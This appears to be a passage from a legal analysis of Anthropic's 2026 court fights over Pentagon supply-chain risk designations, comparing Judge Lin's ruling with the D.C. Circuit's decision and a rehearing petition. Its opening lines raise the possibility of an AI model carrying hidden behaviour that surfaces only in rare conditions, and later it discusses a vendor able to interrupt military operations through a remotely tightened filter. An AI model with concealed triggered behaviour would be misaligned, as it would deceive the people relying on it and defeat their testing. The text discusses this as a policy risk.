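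The government had audited Anthropic's existing software for malicious intrusions and did not claim to have found any. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that no test can rule out hidden behavior that appears only in rare conditions, so a military that uses a large AI model has to trust whoever trained it. That is fair, but it applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The government's other dealings with Anthropic also made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, which NASA and the National Security Agency reportedly began using. Lin doubted that anyone would seek such help from a suspected saboteur.

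The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any, and neither did his six identical letters to congressional committees. One obvious alternative was to stop buying from Anthropic. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also ruled that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk. Given that chance, the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to Claude.

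### What Lin struck down and what she left alone

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban. Lin also found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction to stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

The government won on one important claim, because Lin found that Anthropic had not proved that the president lacked the power to tell every agency to stop using a product. She objected that Trump had used the order to punish a critic. Agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic, and a president who told them to change vendors for ordinary reasons would have a stronger legal case.

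Much of the evidence of harm came from other companies. The Industry Trade Associations (2026), whose members sell technology to the government, told Lin about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Some members didn't know what to do about products they had built with Claude's help. They also feared that the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without findings or process. The Trade Associations (2026) also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic reported worried inquiries from more than a hundred business customers. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

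Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that judges may review national security decisions and that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but it is much weaker evidence that the vendor might commit sabotage.

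### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

In Washington, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 law during the case. It argued that this designation was also retaliation, lacked evidence and violated the required procedures. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly. Their *Order* (2026) weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during the war with Iran.

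The judges seemed divided when they heard the case on May 19. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust in the vendor might justify the designation. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could simply stop buying from the company. Henderson called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

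The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in No. 26-1049 (192 F.4th 537). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. His central finding was that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the supply chain risk designation, as quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

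Katsas also held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. The quotation comes from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Under this reasoning, judges do not need proof that a vendor is planning anything. When a product is hard to predict and the buyer depends on its maker, the buyer's doubts about the maker are part of the risk, and the secretary decides how much risk to accept.

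Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with Katsas, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not". Her remark in May also supports that reading.

### Where the rulings conflict

| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
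| Judges | Lin | Katsas and Rao; Henderson dissenting |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban for contractors | The designation |
| Evidence of risk | None beyond a lack of "trust" | "Ample support" |
| First Amendment | Unlawful retaliation | No violation |
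| Action without advance notice | Unlawful, because nothing was urgent | Lawful |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Differences between the two statutes explain part of this. Anthropic is easier to describe as "any person" who might manipulate a product than as an adversary of the United States, and the 2018 law expressly allows an agency to act before giving notice. So a court could apply both laws correctly and strike down only one designation.

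The differences between the statutes don't explain why Lin and Katsas disagreed about the Constitution, which applied equally in both cases. Lin reviewed a wider set of actions, including the president's insults and a boycott that no law allowed, so she had more evidence of retaliation. But she also found that the section 3252 designation itself punished Anthropic for its statements to the press, while Katsas found no constitutional problem with a designation that Hegseth made the same day over the same dispute. They also disagreed about whether distrust of a vendor is a security risk or only a reason to choose another vendor.

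Neither court has to follow the other, so both rulings apply at once. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Contractors may use Claude for everything else, and civilian agencies may buy it. This is far better for Anthropic than what Hegseth announced in February, but the company still loses the Pentagon as a customer.

### The petition for rehearing

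On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court grants few such requests, usually to resolve a conflict between its own decisions or to settle an exceptionally important question.

Anthropic may be able to show a conflict. On August 18, the D.C. Circuit ruled in a case that the Chinese sensor maker Hesai brought over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, the court held that the government must normally give a company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before applying such a label, unless it shows a particular need for haste. It would be odd if an American company had a weaker right to notice than a Chinese one. On August 19, Anthropic sent the D.C. Circuit a new decision, presumably the Hesai ruling.

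The Pentagon can answer that Congress included an exception for urgent cases in the 2018 law, and that the United States was at war when Hegseth used it. But he also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. If the danger was too urgent to allow 30 days for a reply, it is hard to see why the Pentagon could keep using Claude that long. The best explanation is that the military couldn't replace Claude any faster, which is a reason for a gradual exit but not for denying Anthropic a hearing in the meantime. The government also argued more broadly to Lin that predicting supply-chain risks is its own field of expertise and that judges should defer to it.

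Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split panel and open constitutional question make full-court review plausible. The court does not appear to have acted on the petition by early December.

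Any appeal of Lin's August judgment would go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government's appeal of her March injunction had been waiting for the D.C. Circuit's decision. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about the Constitution and the D.C. Circuit kept its ruling, two appeals courts would disagree over the same dispute. The Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such disagreements.

### A small vendor that asks for a limit

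Suppose a company with 40 employees makes a translation model that a defense contractor builds into software for the Pentagon. The company wants a clause that forbids using the model on Americans' private messages, but the Pentagon insists on all lawful use. Neither ruling prevents the Pentagon from insisting, or from telling the contractor to find another translation model when the company refuses.

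If the Pentagon also wanted to designate the company, it would now have good reason to use the 2018 law. Any challenge would go to the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend one such designation during the case and then upheld it. Anthropic could wait more than six months for a ruling because it had many other customers, but a company that sells mainly to defense contractors might go bankrupt in that time.

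The company could argue that its case is different. Katsas upheld a judgment about a powerful general-purpose model that the military used in wartime, and a translation tool is easier to test and replace. The company could also claim retaliation, as Anthropic did. But most of the evidence that persuaded Lin concerned Anthropic's public statements, and the company would lack that kind of evidence if it had kept its objections private. Speaking out would strengthen its case in court but might make a designation more likely.

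The type of limit would matter too. Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, which helped its case in San Francisco. If the translation company kept a filter it could tighten remotely, the Pentagon could point out that the company really was able to interrupt an operation. That filter would be the best protection for Americans' messages, but also the Pentagon's best evidence of a supply-chain risk.

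Hegseth might never need to designate the company. Its managers know what happened to Anthropic, and they can avoid the risk by dropping the clause.
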